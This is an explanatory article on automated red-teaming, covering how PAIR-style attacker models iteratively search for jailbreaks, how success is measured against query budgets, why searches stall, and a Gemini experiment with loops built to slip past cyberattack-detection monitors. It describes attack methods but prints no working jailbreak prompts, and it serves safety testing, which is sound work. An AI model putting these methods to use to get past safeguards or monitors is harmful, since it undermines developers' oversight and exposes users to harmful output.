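# Stagnation in automated red-teaming: why iterative jailbreak search stalls and how it is kept improving

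## How an automated red-teaming loop works

Automated red-teaming uses one language model, the attacker, to test the safety rules of another, the target. The attacker writes a prompt that might draw out an answer the target should refuse, a scoring program checks the reply, and the attacker revises its prompt based on the result. Developers repeat this cycle many times for each forbidden request. After some rounds, the search often stalls as the revised prompts become similar and further rounds add little. A target that withstands ninety near-copies of one prompt has passed a weaker test than one that withstands ninety different prompts.

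A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request its safeguards should block. It comes from the user, who is working against the model's developers, whereas a prompt injection comes from an outsider who plants instructions in material the model reads for the user.

Developers look for jailbreaks before release because they can only guard against weaknesses they know about. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa et al., 2025) gives the example of GPT-4, which was vulnerable to a type of attack that its safety training had not covered. Human testers are inventive but expensive, and crowdsourced prompts tend to follow a template. A fixed collection of known jailbreaks is inexpensive to run, but it shows little about how a defence will hold up against attacks adapted to it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) tested 12 published defences, most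 of which had reported attack success rates near zero, using an attack chosen and tuned for each. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

### The parts of the loop

Purpura and colleagues find that automated systems share one framework, though they differ in detail. An attacker model writes a prompt, and the target model, which is the model under test, answers it. A judge then decides whether the reply is harmful compliance. The judge can be another language model, a trained classifier or a list of refusal phrases. The attacker model receives the verdict as feedback, usually together with the reply, and the next round begins. Each search focuses on a single behaviour, meaning one forbidden request from a test set.

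The loop also needs a stopping rule. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Menon and Cheng, 2026) states the usual one, which ends the search at the first success or after a maximum number of calls to the target. Under this rule, searches for easy behaviours end early, so a long campaign spends most of its calls on behaviours it has not yet elicited, and a stall on those wastes the most calls.

### PAIR, the reference design

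*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), which later work still uses as a baseline.

The attacker model starts from a system prompt, an instruction given before the conversation. The system prompt names the behaviour to elicit, describes a general approach to persuasion, gives a few examples with explanations and specifies the output format. Each output contains a short assessment of the last attempt, with ideas for improving on it, and a new prompt. Chao and colleagues wrote three versions of the system prompt, each with a different approach, and used them side by side.

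In each round, the target model receives only the new prompt, as the start of a new conversation. The attacker alone has a record of earlier rounds.

The judge scores the prompt and the reply together. In the basic algorithm the score is 1 or 0. A general-purpose language model acting as the judge rates the reply from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counts as a jailbreak. To choose a judge, Chao and colleagues had three experts label 100 prompt-reply pairs and compared six candidates with the majority vote. GPT-4 agreed with the experts most often (88%) but mislabeled 16% of the harmless replies as jailbreaks. They chose Llama Guard, an openly available safety classifier, which mislabeled only 7% of the harmless replies but missed 47% of the real jailbreaks, so their reported success rates are probably too low.

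After a failure, the loop adds the prompt, the reply and the score to the attacker's conversation and asks the attacker to try again. In long runs, it drops the oldest rounds to keep the conversation within the attacker's context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). If the judge gives only yes-or-no verdicts, every failed round scores 0, so the attacker can learn only from the wording of the target's refusals and from its own commentary on them.

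How well this works depends heavily on the attacker. Against Vicuna-13B, an open model with light safeguards, PAIR succeeded on 88% of behaviours with Mixtral as the attacker, 78% with Vicuna itself and 69% with GPT-3.5. Chao and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 did worse because of its safety training and its trouble keeping to the format. In a separate comparison, success fell from 93% to 76% without the examples in the system prompt, and to 87% without the written assessment. The choice of system prompt also mattered, as one of the three produced 82 of the 88 jailbreaks on Vicuna.

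#### Many short streams or a few long ones

A PAIR search can run several independent conversations, called streams, on the same behaviour at once. With N streams of at most K rounds each, the search makes at most N × K calls to the target. For a given number of calls, the tester has to choose between more streams, which sample more openings, and more rounds per stream, which give each opening more chances to improve.

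Chao and colleagues chose breadth over depth, running 30 streams of three rounds each, or 90 calls at most. They had tried streams of up to 12 rounds and found that a jailbreak was most likely to come from the first or second query, with diminishing returns after that. In an early report of the stall, they write that performance fell beyond 50 rounds and describe the attacker as "stuck in a generation loop".

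The result comes from one pairing, Mixtral attacking Vicuna, and early success is to be expected because Vicuna is an easy target. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 undisguised forbidden requests to the smaller Vicuna-7B in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. A language-model judge counted 24% of the replies as compliance, and a trained classifier counted 4%. Neither counted any of Llama 2 7B's replies to the same requests as compliance.

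Successful searches can run well past three rounds on harder targets. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) ran PAIR for up to 100 rounds per behaviour and published the success rate and the average number of calls, with failures counted as 100 calls. These figures imply that successful searches averaged about 10 calls against Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o, and about 26 and 30 against OpenAI's two open-weight gpt-oss models. Many of the successes against the gpt-oss models must therefore have come long after the third round. A three-round limit suited the targets of 2023 but does not necessarily suit others. The case for breadth may still hold, since nobody ran 30 short streams against the same models for comparison.

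#### What became of the success rates

The headline figures from 2023 and 2024 are now history. The table sets them beside two re-runs from 2026.

| Run | Attacker model | Rounds per behaviour | Judge | Success rate by target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chao and colleagues | Mixtral 8x7B | 30 streams of 3 | Llama Guard | Vicuna-13B 88%, Gemini-Pro 73%, GPT-3.5 51%, GPT-4 48%, Llama 2 7B 4%, Claude 1 3%, Claude 2 0% |
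| He and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | up to 100 | Llama Guard 4 | Llama 3.1 8B 79.5%, GPT-4o 78.5%, Llama 3.1 70B 74.5%, gpt-oss models 41.0% and 30.5% |
| Menon and Cheng | Gemma 4 12B | 20 | Gemma 4 26B | Zephyr-7B 60%, Mistral-7B 31%, Vicuna-7B 17% |

The fall from 88% to 17% between the two Vicuna runs may be due to any of the attacker, the judge, the number of calls or the size of the target, all of which changed. Newer safeguards cannot explain it, because both models belong to the same generation (version 1.5).

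More recent models vary widely in their robustness to PAIR. *aiXamine* (2026), which compares models on safety and security, scores this robustness, with higher scores being safer. Alibaba's open Qwen3.5-27B scores 99, Claude 4.5 scores 96 and GPT-5 scores 75, but Grok 4.1 scores only 38 and Gemini 3 only 20. Gemini 3 scores about 95 against direct jailbreaks, which do not adapt to its replies, so a tester who used only those would have thought it nearly as safe as Claude.

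Attack success rates against Anthropic's 2026 models are low. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested several automated attacks, including PAIR, and counted a jailbreak only if four of five independent judge models confirmed it. The strongest family of attacks, a tree search that pursues several lines of revision at once, succeeded on 8.8% of requests against Fable 5.1, 8.5% against Opus 4.8 and 5.0% against Fable 5. These averages hide weak spots, such as cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, where PAIR succeeded 18.5% of the time. Because most searches fail on targets like these, the larger part of the test is what a loop does in its later rounds.

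### The search problem and the levels of access

The attacker model has to find a prompt P such that, when the target generates a reply R to P, the judge returns 1 for the pair (P, R).

Prompts are made of tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^90 different sequences of only 20 tokens, so a search can test only a tiny fraction of them. Scores also don't change smoothly from one prompt to the next. Nasr and colleagues note that small changes in wording can cause large and unpredictable shifts in a model's behaviour, so a prompt one word away from a success may fail outright. Each test requires a call to the target, and the resulting score is noisy because judges make mistakes and most deployed models generate their replies partly at random. A setting called temperature controls this randomness. Chao and colleagues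 set it to 0 for the target, which removes nearly all randomness from its replies, and to 1 for the attacker, to encourage variety.

How much a search can learn from one call depends on its access to the target. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels.

- With access to the model's weights, the tester can observe its internal states and compute gradients, which indicate how a small change in the input would alter the output.
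- With access to token probabilities, the tester has no view of the inside but receives the model's scores for every possible next token. A prompt that makes a refusal slightly less likely then registers as progress, even if the reply still reads as a refusal.
- With access to text only, the tester gets the finished reply, and two refusals look equally bad however close one of them came to compliance.

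Gradients are in practice a poor guide for finding jailbreaks, even for developers who hold the weights of their own models. They describe tiny continuous changes, whereas a prompt can only change by whole tokens. Nasr and colleagues call current gradient-based attacks unreliable and generally recommend methods that work directly on text. Gradient-based attacks also need many queries. The best-known, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), tunes a short string of tokens by trying 512 candidates at each of 500 steps, which makes 256,000 queries per behaviour, compared with at most 90 for PAIR. Because PAIR needs only text, it can test a commercial model from the outside, under the conditions an ordinary user would face. Its prompts are also readable sentences that a developer can learn from.

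### Attack success rate and query budget

The attack success rate is the share of behaviours for which the judge marks at least one reply as a success. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name is misleading, because the rate counts behaviours elicited rather than successful attacks. A behaviour elicited once in 90 attempts counts as much as one elicited every time.

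The attack success rate (ASR) should therefore be reported with the query budget, which is the number of calls to the target that the search may make for each behaviour. He et al. include the budget in their metric, ASR@B, which is the share of behaviours for which at least one of the first B calls succeeded. They count calls to the target because every attack makes them, anyone can count them, and providers ration access and may suspend accounts that send repeated adversarial queries.

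Success rates can mislead when they are reported without the call budget. Suppose laboratory A tests a model with an attack that has a 1% chance of success on each call, and allows 90 calls per behaviour. Laboratory B tests the same model with a better attack that has a 5% chance, but allows only 10 calls. If the calls are independent, the chance of at least one success in K calls is 1 − (1 − p)^K, where p is the chance of success on a single call. Laboratory A would therefore report a success rate of about 60% and laboratory B about 40%, and a reader who saw only these rates would pick the weaker attack. With equal budgets, the rates for A and B would be about 10% and 40% at 10 calls, and 60% and 99% at 90 calls.

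Some published comparisons are similarly flawed because they give one method more attempts than another. Chouldechova and colleagues examine one in which a new method scored 89% and GCG 31%, but the new method had 392 replies per behaviour to choose from and GCG had one. They also sent undisguised requests to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each at a very high temperature, and got at least one success on 83% of them. That was more than most of the elaborate jailbreaks in an earlier study achieved on that model, although the judges were not identical. Nguyen and colleagues repeated undisguised requests to the same model 100 times at an ordinary temperature and reached 50%, according to their language-model judge. Any loop said to learn from feedback should beat plain repetition at the same budget.

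Even when two methods get the same budget, which one does better can depend on how large that budget is. Against Llama 3.1 8B, He and colleagues compared a tree search with a method that resubmits randomly altered copies of the request. The tree search had the higher success rate after five calls, 60.5% to 43.5%, but the random method was ahead after 100, 96.0% to 91.5%. They recommend publishing the whole curve of success against budget.

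An attack uses computation beyond its calls to the target. Some methods make fewer calls by having the attacker model rewrite each prompt many times before sending it. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) prefer to count total computation, because attacks on two models can both reach a 100% success rate even if one model took ten times as much effort to break. For closed models, however, outsiders can only estimate that total.

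The formula in the invented case assumes that each call has the same chance of success, but Nguyen and colleagues warn that this need not hold for attacks that adapt. In a loop like PAIR, each prompt builds on the one before, so the chance may rise as the attacker model learns or fall as it begins to repeat itself. The effect of repeating a prompt depends on the target's temperature. At an ordinary setting, the repeat is at least another try with the same chance of success. At temperature 0, which He and colleagues used for all their targets, it should produce the same reply and use up a call.

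## Telling a stalled search from one that has used up the easy cases

The success rate of nearly every automated search rises quickly and then levels off. Sometimes this happens because the attacker has begun to repeat itself, and a different search would do better with the same number of calls. It can also happen because the search has already elicited the easy behaviours and only hard ones remain, even though the attacker works as well as it did at the start. A developer who mistakes a stalled search for one that has used up the easy cases will think the target is safer than it is. The opposite mistake will lead the developer to replace an attacker that works.

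### What to measure

Repetition can be measured from the prompts alone, without the judge's scores. A common measure is the distance between the prompts' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For two prompts with embeddings u and v, the cosine distance is 1 − (u · v)/(|u||v|), which is 0 if the lists point in the same direction and grows as their directions diverge. All the prompts in a search ask for the same thing, so they lie fairly close together even if the attacker wrote each one without seeing the others. The tester should therefore compare the distance between successive prompts with the distance between prompts written independently for the same behaviour. Even then, this comparison can miss a repeated strategy, because an attacker that changes the names and setting of a story may still be using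 the same approach.

Another check uses the target's replies. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), which studies attacks that sample many times, recommends counting the distinct replies to N attempts at a behaviour and dividing by N. The median ratio was between 0.97 and 1.00 in its main experiments. A ratio far below 1 means that many attempts were effectively duplicates. A high ratio is weaker evidence that the attempts differed, because a target that generates its replies partly at random will word its refusals differently even if the prompts are identical.

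A search is on a plateau while its scores are not improving. The usual measure is the best score so far, which is the highest rating the judge has given any reply in the search. With a yes-or-no judge, this score stays at 0 until the search succeeds, so every unfinished search is on a plateau.

The best graded score can level off even when nothing is wrong with the attacker. Suppose the attacker learns nothing, and each round's score is an independent draw from the same distribution. Ignoring ties, the chance that round t sets a new record is 1/t, which is 50% in round 2, 10% in round 10 and 2% in round 50. The best score therefore tends to rise in the early rounds and rarely after that, even though the attacker's ability hasn't changed.

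The per-round success rate is calculated across the test set as the number of behaviours that first succeed in a round, divided by the number still unsolved when the round begins. The attack success rate divides by all behaviours instead, so it flattens even when the per-round rate is constant, because fewer behaviours remain unsolved.

These measures can change independently. Near-copies of one prompt can still succeed if the target's replies vary at random, as repeated plain requests to Llama 2 did. An attacker can also send twenty quite different prompts and fail with all of them. The per-round success rate can also collapse without any repetition.

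### A falling rate from an attacker that never gets worse

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 behaviours, half are easy, with a 0.5 chance of success in each round, and half are hard, with a 0.02 chance. These chances never change. The table gives the expected numbers.

| Round | Easy behaviours left | Hard behaviours left | New successes | Per-round success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 260 | 26% |
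| 2 | 250 | 490 | 135 | 18% |
| 3 | 125 | 480 | 72 | 12% |
| 4 | 63 | 471 | 41 | 8% |
| 5 | 31 | 461 | 25 | 5% |
| 10 | 1 | 417 | 9 | 2% |

The rate falls from 26% to 5% in five rounds because the easy behaviours drop out, and the average approaches the 2% chance that the hard ones have had throughout. A tester who saw only the last column would probably conclude, wrongly, that the search had stalled.

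PAIR's early successes and diminishing returns are as consistent with having used up the easy cases as with a stall. Chao and colleagues' remark about a "generation loop" is evidence of repetition, but the falling yield alone is not.

### The same decline in repeated sampling

Repeated sampling, which resubmits randomly altered copies of a request until one succeeds, is a useful control. It uses no feedback, so it cannot get stuck, and any fall in its yield must come from a change in the mix of behaviours.

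*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) found that the attack success rate (ASR) under this method rose predictably with the number of attempts per behaviour, N, across many models and kinds of input. The rate roughly satisfied −log(ASR) = aN^(−b), a power law in which a and b are constants fitted to each model. The researchers could use this curve to forecast the results of large runs from a tenth of the samples.

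The power law was puzzling at first because, if a behaviour has a fixed chance p of success per attempt, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially, much faster than any power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) checked this in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, using the original jailbreaking data on 159 behaviours. The failure rate for each behaviour fell exponentially, and only the average across behaviours followed a power law.

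Their explanation depends on how many behaviours have a very small p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Suppose that near zero the density of behaviours with chance p is C·p^(b−1), where C and b are constants. For small p, the chance that k attempts all fail, (1 − p)^k, is close to e^(−pk). Averaging this over the behaviours gives a failure rate of about C·Γ(b)·k^(−b), where the gamma function Γ(b) is fixed for a given b. This is a power law with exponent b. Among behaviours still unsolved, the success rate per attempt therefore falls roughly as b/k, so doubling the number of attempts roughly halves it, even though the chance of success on any given behaviour is the same at every attempt.

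Llama 3 8B's failure rate fell faster than a power law, an exception that supports the account. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that jailbreaks had succeeded for every behaviour within the sampling budget, so no group of very hard cases slowed the fall in the average.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the decline with stronger attacks in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. One attack used Jailbreak-R1, a model trained to write jailbreaks, which wrote each prompt independently. Against GPT-4.1-mini, it succeeded on 83.7% of behaviours within 20 attempts, 93.3% within 50 and 98.8% within 200. These figures imply that the average success rate per attempt on the behaviours still unsolved was about 9% over the first 20 attempts, 3% over the next 30 and 1% over the following 150. The rate fell by almost nine-tenths even though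 earlier failures had no influence on later prompts.

Feng and colleagues model the spread of difficulty with a Beta distribution, which covers values from 0 to 1 and has two parameters, α and β. The expected success rate in round t among behaviours that have failed so far is then α/(α + β + t − 1). With α = 0.4 and β = 4, the values they use in a simulation, the rate is 9% in round 1, 3% in round 10 and 0.4% in round 100. A tester who has estimated α and β from fresh attempts can use this formula to predict how steeply the success rate would fall from difficulty alone.

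The right curve differs between targets, and its exact form is disputed. Biroli (2026) argues in *Escaping Alignment* that the exponent b drifts as the number of attempts grows, so there is no clean power law. He tested small open models with up to 10,000 attempts on each, mostly by adding random noise to their internal representation of the prompt. In his fits, two models had similar typical difficulty, but difficulty varied much more across prompts on one than on the other. A prompt one standard deviation harder than typical was about 6.6 times less likely to succeed per attempt on Llama 3.1 8B, but only 1.7 times less likely on Qwen2.5-3B. A steep fall in yield that is normal on the Llama model would therefore be suspicious on the Qwen model. Biroli excludes iterative attacks such as PAIR from his statistical model because their attempts are not independent.

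### Charging for late successes

Since late rounds produce few successes, a tester may want a metric that takes their cost into account. Menon and Cheng propose one, called ASR_STEP, which gives less credit to a success the more calls it took. They are concerned with detection, as each extra call gives the deployed system another chance to notice the attack. The score for one behaviour is

Z = max{0, S − c(K/N)²}

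where S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, K is the number of calls to the target after the first, N is the upper limit on K, and c is the size of the penalty. ASR_STEP is the average of Z over all behaviours. Menon and Cheng set c to 0.2, so a success on the first call scores 1, a success that uses half the extra calls scores 0.95, and one that uses them all scores 0.8.

In Menon and Cheng's experiments, PAIR scored 13.6% on Vicuna, 24.8% on Mistral and 48% on Zephyr. Each figure is exactly 0.8 times the plain success rate, so the calculation applied the full penalty to every success, as if it had come in the last round. They write that PAIR used all 20 rounds, although by their definition a search ends at its first success. They attribute the size of the discount to a higher cost per round, and suggest that many of PAIR's rewritten prompts stayed so close to the original request that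 they triggered the target's safeguards. Even if the prompts did so, that would not produce an identical 20% discount on three models. The PAIR figures therefore do not show when the successes came. The discounts for GCG, the gradient-based attack, vary slightly, from 15% to 16% of the original score.

Even with correct call counts, ASR_STEP would not reveal a stall. A failed search scores 0 whether it made two calls or twenty, so wasted rounds do not lower its score. A late success loses the same credit whether the attacker had been repeating itself or the behaviour was hard to elicit. The score also depends on the limit, N, that the tester chose. A success on the eleventh call scores 0.8 if N is 10, 0.95 if N is 20 and 0.998 if N is 100.

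### The comparison with fresh attempts

The way to settle the matter is to ask whether fresh attempts would have done better with the same number of calls. The first round of a loop is itself a fresh attempt, so the tester only has to run the loop several times on each behaviour. If M of N runs succeed in the first round, M/N estimates the chance of success for one fresh attempt. The formula for independent calls then gives the chance of at least one success in T fresh attempts as

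1 − (1 − M/N)^T

and the tester compares it with the share of the N runs that succeeded within T rounds. Suppose 5 of 20 runs succeed in the first round. Five fresh attempts would succeed 76% of the time. If only 12 of the 20 loops (60%) have succeeded by round 5, the attacker would have done better to forget its failures and start again each time. At T = 1 the two figures are equal by construction, so any gap must come from the later rounds.

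The formula assumes that every fresh attempt has the same chance of success, which is reasonable for attempts at one behaviour but not across behaviours. The tester therefore has to apply it to each behaviour separately and average the results. For example, a single attempt might succeed 20% of the time on each of two test sets. In the first, every behaviour has a 20% chance, and ten fresh attempts succeed on 89% of them. In the second, attempts always succeed on a fifth of the behaviours and never on the rest, so ten attempts succeed on only 20%. Applying the formula to the overall rate would give 89% for both sets and make any loop look stalled on the second. For the 1,000 behaviours in the table, it would predict 78% success after five rounds, but the true figure for an attacker that never gets worse is 53%.

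Published comparisons often omit the baseline of repeated independent attempts. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports 86% success for five-turn attacks and 35% for single-turn attacks, and attributes the difference to the attacker's adaptation during the conversation. Five independent single-turn attempts would reach 88% if all behaviours were equally difficult, and less if they were not, down to 35% if every attempt succeeded on the same behaviours. The two published rates are therefore compatible with adaptation having helped a great deal or not at all.

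The baseline also tends to be too low, which favours the loop in the comparison. A behaviour with no first-round success gets a baseline of zero for every T, even if its true chance is small but positive. Feng and colleagues used the same formula as a naive method for predicting success after 1,000 attempts from 100. Its predictions were off by 12 percentage points on average, against 1.7 for their own method, and were never too high. For T no larger than N, the tester can avoid the problem by calculating the chance that a random selection of T of the N recorded attempts includes a success, as *Depth, Not Breadth* does. With one success in 20 attempts and T = 10, this gives 50%, while the simpler formula gives 40%. Because the simpler formula tends to give low estimates, a loop that does worse than it predicts has very probably stalled.

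A loop that beats fresh attempts has passed only a minimum test, because another search might do better. If the loop and the fresh attempts level off at the same success rate, the remaining behaviours are hard for that attacker, though one with different strategies may find them easier.

Testers can also make the comparison mid-campaign by giving each unsolved behaviour one fresh attempt. In the example, about 468 behaviours remain after round 5, and a fresh attempt would succeed on 3.6% of them, or about 17. If round 6 of the loop solves far fewer than that, such as two, the search has stalled. The comparison is unreliable on small test sets. With 50 behaviours instead of 1,000, a sound loop would have a 43% chance of no successes in round 6.

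### The test on Gemini

Google DeepMind ran the full comparison while developing monitors to detect requests for help with cyberattacks (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*). The team needed attacks that could adapt to these monitors, so it built a loop modelled on PAIR. After each turn, the attacker received the history of its attempts, including whether each one had got past the monitor and whether it had jailbroken the target.

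An attempt counted as a success only if it did both. A scoring model compared the reply with the answer that a version of Gemini without safety training gave to the original, undisguised request, and the reply had to be at least as harmful. This prevented the attacker from succeeding by making the request harmless, which would have made later rounds look better than they were.

The team took 100 random requests from its test set and ran the loop 20 times on each, for up to 10 turns. They call each run a seed, so N in the formula is the 20 runs on a single request. They applied the formula to each request separately and then added up the results, so differences in difficulty between requests cannot explain the outcome. For every T above 1, repeating the first turn independently beat the adaptive loop.

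Poor instructions to the attacker could have caused this, so Kramár and colleagues improved them with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly modifies a program and builds on the versions that score best. The success rate of a single turn rose from 20% to 26%, but repeated first turns still beat the loop for every T above 1. The better instructions had also improved the first turn, which raised the baseline that later turns had to beat.

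In a further variant, the attacker also saw three randomly chosen attempts from other seeds at earlier turns, both successes and failures. The loop then performed better, but by a negligible margin. The team decided that this did not justify the extra complexity and computation, and used a single turn for their main results. Even the small advantage may be overstated. The description suggests that the successes shown to the attacker came from the same request, and if so, the tester already had a jailbreak for that request and had no need to continue.

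Kramár and colleagues note that their results do not contradict the PAIR results, because Chao and colleagues never compared PAIR with this baseline. PAIR uses many short streams, so it already spends much of its budget on fresh openings.

The experiment is the strongest evidence here that feedback can make a search worse, but it covers only one kind of request, one family of targets and at most ten turns. Fresh attempts also succeeded fairly often, at 20% to 26%. Against a target that almost always refuses them, this baseline would be close to zero, and a search with feedback could exceed it much more easily. The comparison also does not show what went wrong in the later turns. The attacker may have sent near-copies of its failed prompts or kept rewording an approach that could not work.

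## Why an attacker model repeats itself

The attacker model can itself cause both near-copies of failed prompts and constant rewording of a hopeless approach, for four likely reasons. Preference training narrows what it writes. The record of earlier rounds makes it more likely to repeat text it has already produced. It may refuse to write attacks, or drift away from its task in a long conversation. An instruction to improve a failed prompt encourages small edits. Researchers have observed refusal and drift directly in red-teaming. The evidence for the other three causes comes from tasks such as creative writing, paraphrasing and web search, so their role in stalled attacks is inferred.

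Preference training affects every prompt the attacker writes, including the first, so it makes even fresh attempts resemble each other. This can lower a whole campaign's success rate, but it cannot by itself explain why repeated first turns beat the adaptive loop in the Gemini experiment, because the same attacker wrote both. The gap must come from something that changes once the attacker has a history.

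### Preference training narrows the range of prompts

Developers build a chat model in stages. A base model first learns to predict text, and supervised fine-tuning on example answers then teaches it to follow instructions. In preference training, people compare or rate answers, and the developer fits a reward r(y) that predicts how much they will like an answer y. Training then looks for the distribution π over answers that maximises

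E[r(y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref)

where π_ref is the reference model, usually the model before this stage. The KL divergence measures how far π has moved from π_ref, and β sets the penalty for moving.

For a given prompt, this objective is equal to β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*), where

π*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)/Z

and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the optimum is π* itself. Training therefore multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

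*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same optimum and notes that any answer possible under π_ref remains possible under π*. It presents this as a guarantee against mode collapse, the concentration of a model's outputs on a few kinds of answer. The guarantee is of little use to a tester. Suppose two approaches start out equally likely, one earns one more point of reward, and β is 0.1. The preferred approach becomes e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely as the other, so an attacker would be very unlikely to try the other in a search of 90 calls. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues that under common settings, such as a weak penalty, the optimum itself concentrates on few answers. Training that works exactly as specified may therefore produce a collapsed model. The same formula applies to attackers trained by reinforcement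 learning to produce jailbreaks, and these attackers can collapse much further.

When several answers have equal rewards, the exponential factor is the same for all of them, so their relative probabilities should stay as they were in π_ref. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, explain why the distribution narrows even then. They propose that raters have a typicality bias, a preference for familiar text regardless of its merit, and model the reward as

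r(y) = r_true(y) + α·log π_ref(y) + ε

where r_true is the real usefulness of the answer, α is the strength of the bias, and ε is a noise term that depends only on the prompt. The base model's log-probability stands in for familiarity. Substituting this into the optimum gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ·exp(r_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which sharpens the distribution. If two equally useful answers have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and γ is 4, the first rises to 0.6⁴/(0.6⁴ + 0.4⁴), or about 0.84, and the second falls to about 0.16.

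The effect is larger when there are more options. Suppose an attacker chooses among ten approaches, picking the most familiar one 19% of the time and each of the other nine 9% of the time. At γ = 4, the familiar approach rises to 69% and the others fall to about 3.5% each. Ten fresh attempts would cover 3.7 different approaches on average, down from 6.4. The familiar approach may also be the one the target's developers are most likely to have trained against.

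To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from a public set of human ratings. Both answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. Raters still found the more typical answer more helpful, with an estimated α of 0.57 or 0.65 depending on which base model measured typicality. These values cannot be used directly in the formula for γ, because they apply to the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For a 200-token answer, an α of 0.57 on the average is only about 0.003 on the total. The test supports the direction of the effect but does not show that γ is anywhere near 4.

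Zhang and colleagues also measured diversity at successive stages of training in Tulu 3, an open 70-billion-parameter model. They asked the model to continue poems and calculated diversity as one minus the average similarity of the continuations' embeddings. Diversity was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after preference training. Each stage roughly halved it, but typicality bias in the ratings can explain only the second drop, because the first, which was larger in percentage points, came before any preference data was used.

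Supervised fine-tuning does not always reduce variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some fine-tuned models produce more varied output than the data they should match, and that whether variety is too high or too low depends on the model and the dataset. A tester should therefore measure how varied an attacker's fresh attempts are before attributing a poor result to mode collapse.

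A collapsed model may still be able to produce the missing answers. When a model was asked three times to continue a story from the words "Without a goodbye", it began each version with the disappearance of a woman called Elara. When Zhang and colleagues asked for several continuations at once, each with its probability, the stories covered an email from an old friend, the death of the last star and a DJ's collapse. This technique raised the diversity of preference-trained Tulu on the poems from 10.8% to about 30%. The probabilities may be unnecessary. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the technique with a plain request for all possible answers to simple questions. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 93% of the valid ones with the plain request and 87% when also asked for probabilities. Llama 8B did slightly better with probabilities, at 94% against 92%.

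Switching to another company's model may add less variety than a tester would expect. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 26,000 real requests that have many reasonable answers. According to the technology news site The Decoder, it found that individual models repeat themselves and that models from different companies produce the same concepts, sometimes in identical words. The choice of attacker still matters, since PAIR's success rate depended heavily on which model it used.

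### Earlier prompts steer the next one

A language model continues the text it is given, so after reading ten similar prompts it is likely to write another like them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, studied a simple case of a model working on its own output. They had a model paraphrase a human-written text, then paraphrase the paraphrase, and so on for 15 rounds. Most texts can be paraphrased in a vast number of ways, so the versions could in principle have kept changing.

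Instead, the versions began to alternate between two groups of similar wordings. Wang and colleagues measured this with

τ = 1 − the average of d(T_i, T_{i−2})

where T_i is the version in round i and d is the edit distance, the share of characters that must change to turn one text into another. A τ of 1 means that each version is identical to the one two rounds earlier. In English, τ was 0.60 for Llama 3 70B, 0.81 for GPT-4o and 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B. The models also became more certain of their output from round to round. By the end, predicting the previous version from the current one was about as easy as predicting the next.

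The alternation continued even when the researchers randomly chose one of four differently worded instructions each round, and when they rotated among four models. Raising the temperature made successive versions differ more but didn't stop the alternation, and raising it further only produced nonsense. Other changes weakened the pattern to varying degrees, as the table shows. In the last three rows, the researchers altered 5% of the text after each round.

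| Change to the procedure | τ without the change | τ with the change |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions that demand more varied grammar and syntax | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Inserting or deleting words at random | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Swapping the positions of words | 0.77 | 0.62 |

Even at a τ of 0.67, versions two rounds apart differ by only 0.33 on average, about half the 0.68 that Wang and colleagues give for a direct paraphrase. Replacing words with synonyms made the least difference, probably because the models were already doing mostly that after the first round.

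Showing the model more of its history did not stop the repetition either. When Wang and colleagues gave it both the current and previous versions and asked for something different from each, it cycled through three versions instead of two. A tester who compares each prompt only with the one before it would miss such cycles, because consecutive versions can look different.

The design probably exaggerates the effect. In each round, the researchers generated ten candidates and kept the one to which the model assigned the highest probability. Choosing a candidate at random reduced the cycling. Paraphrasing also requires the meaning to stay the same, and any paraphrase can lead back to the text it came from. An attacker, however, can change the content of its prompt, and it receives new information in each round from the target's reply and the judge's verdict.

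But new information does not always prevent repetition. In *Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents*, Cao, Sathe and colleagues (2026) studied agents that solve maths problems by running code and answer factual questions by searching the web. Like an attacker, these agents try something, see the result and try again. The researchers trained small models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on successful runs by GPT-4.1. They then scored each step by its highest overlap with any earlier step, so that they would also detect longer cycles.

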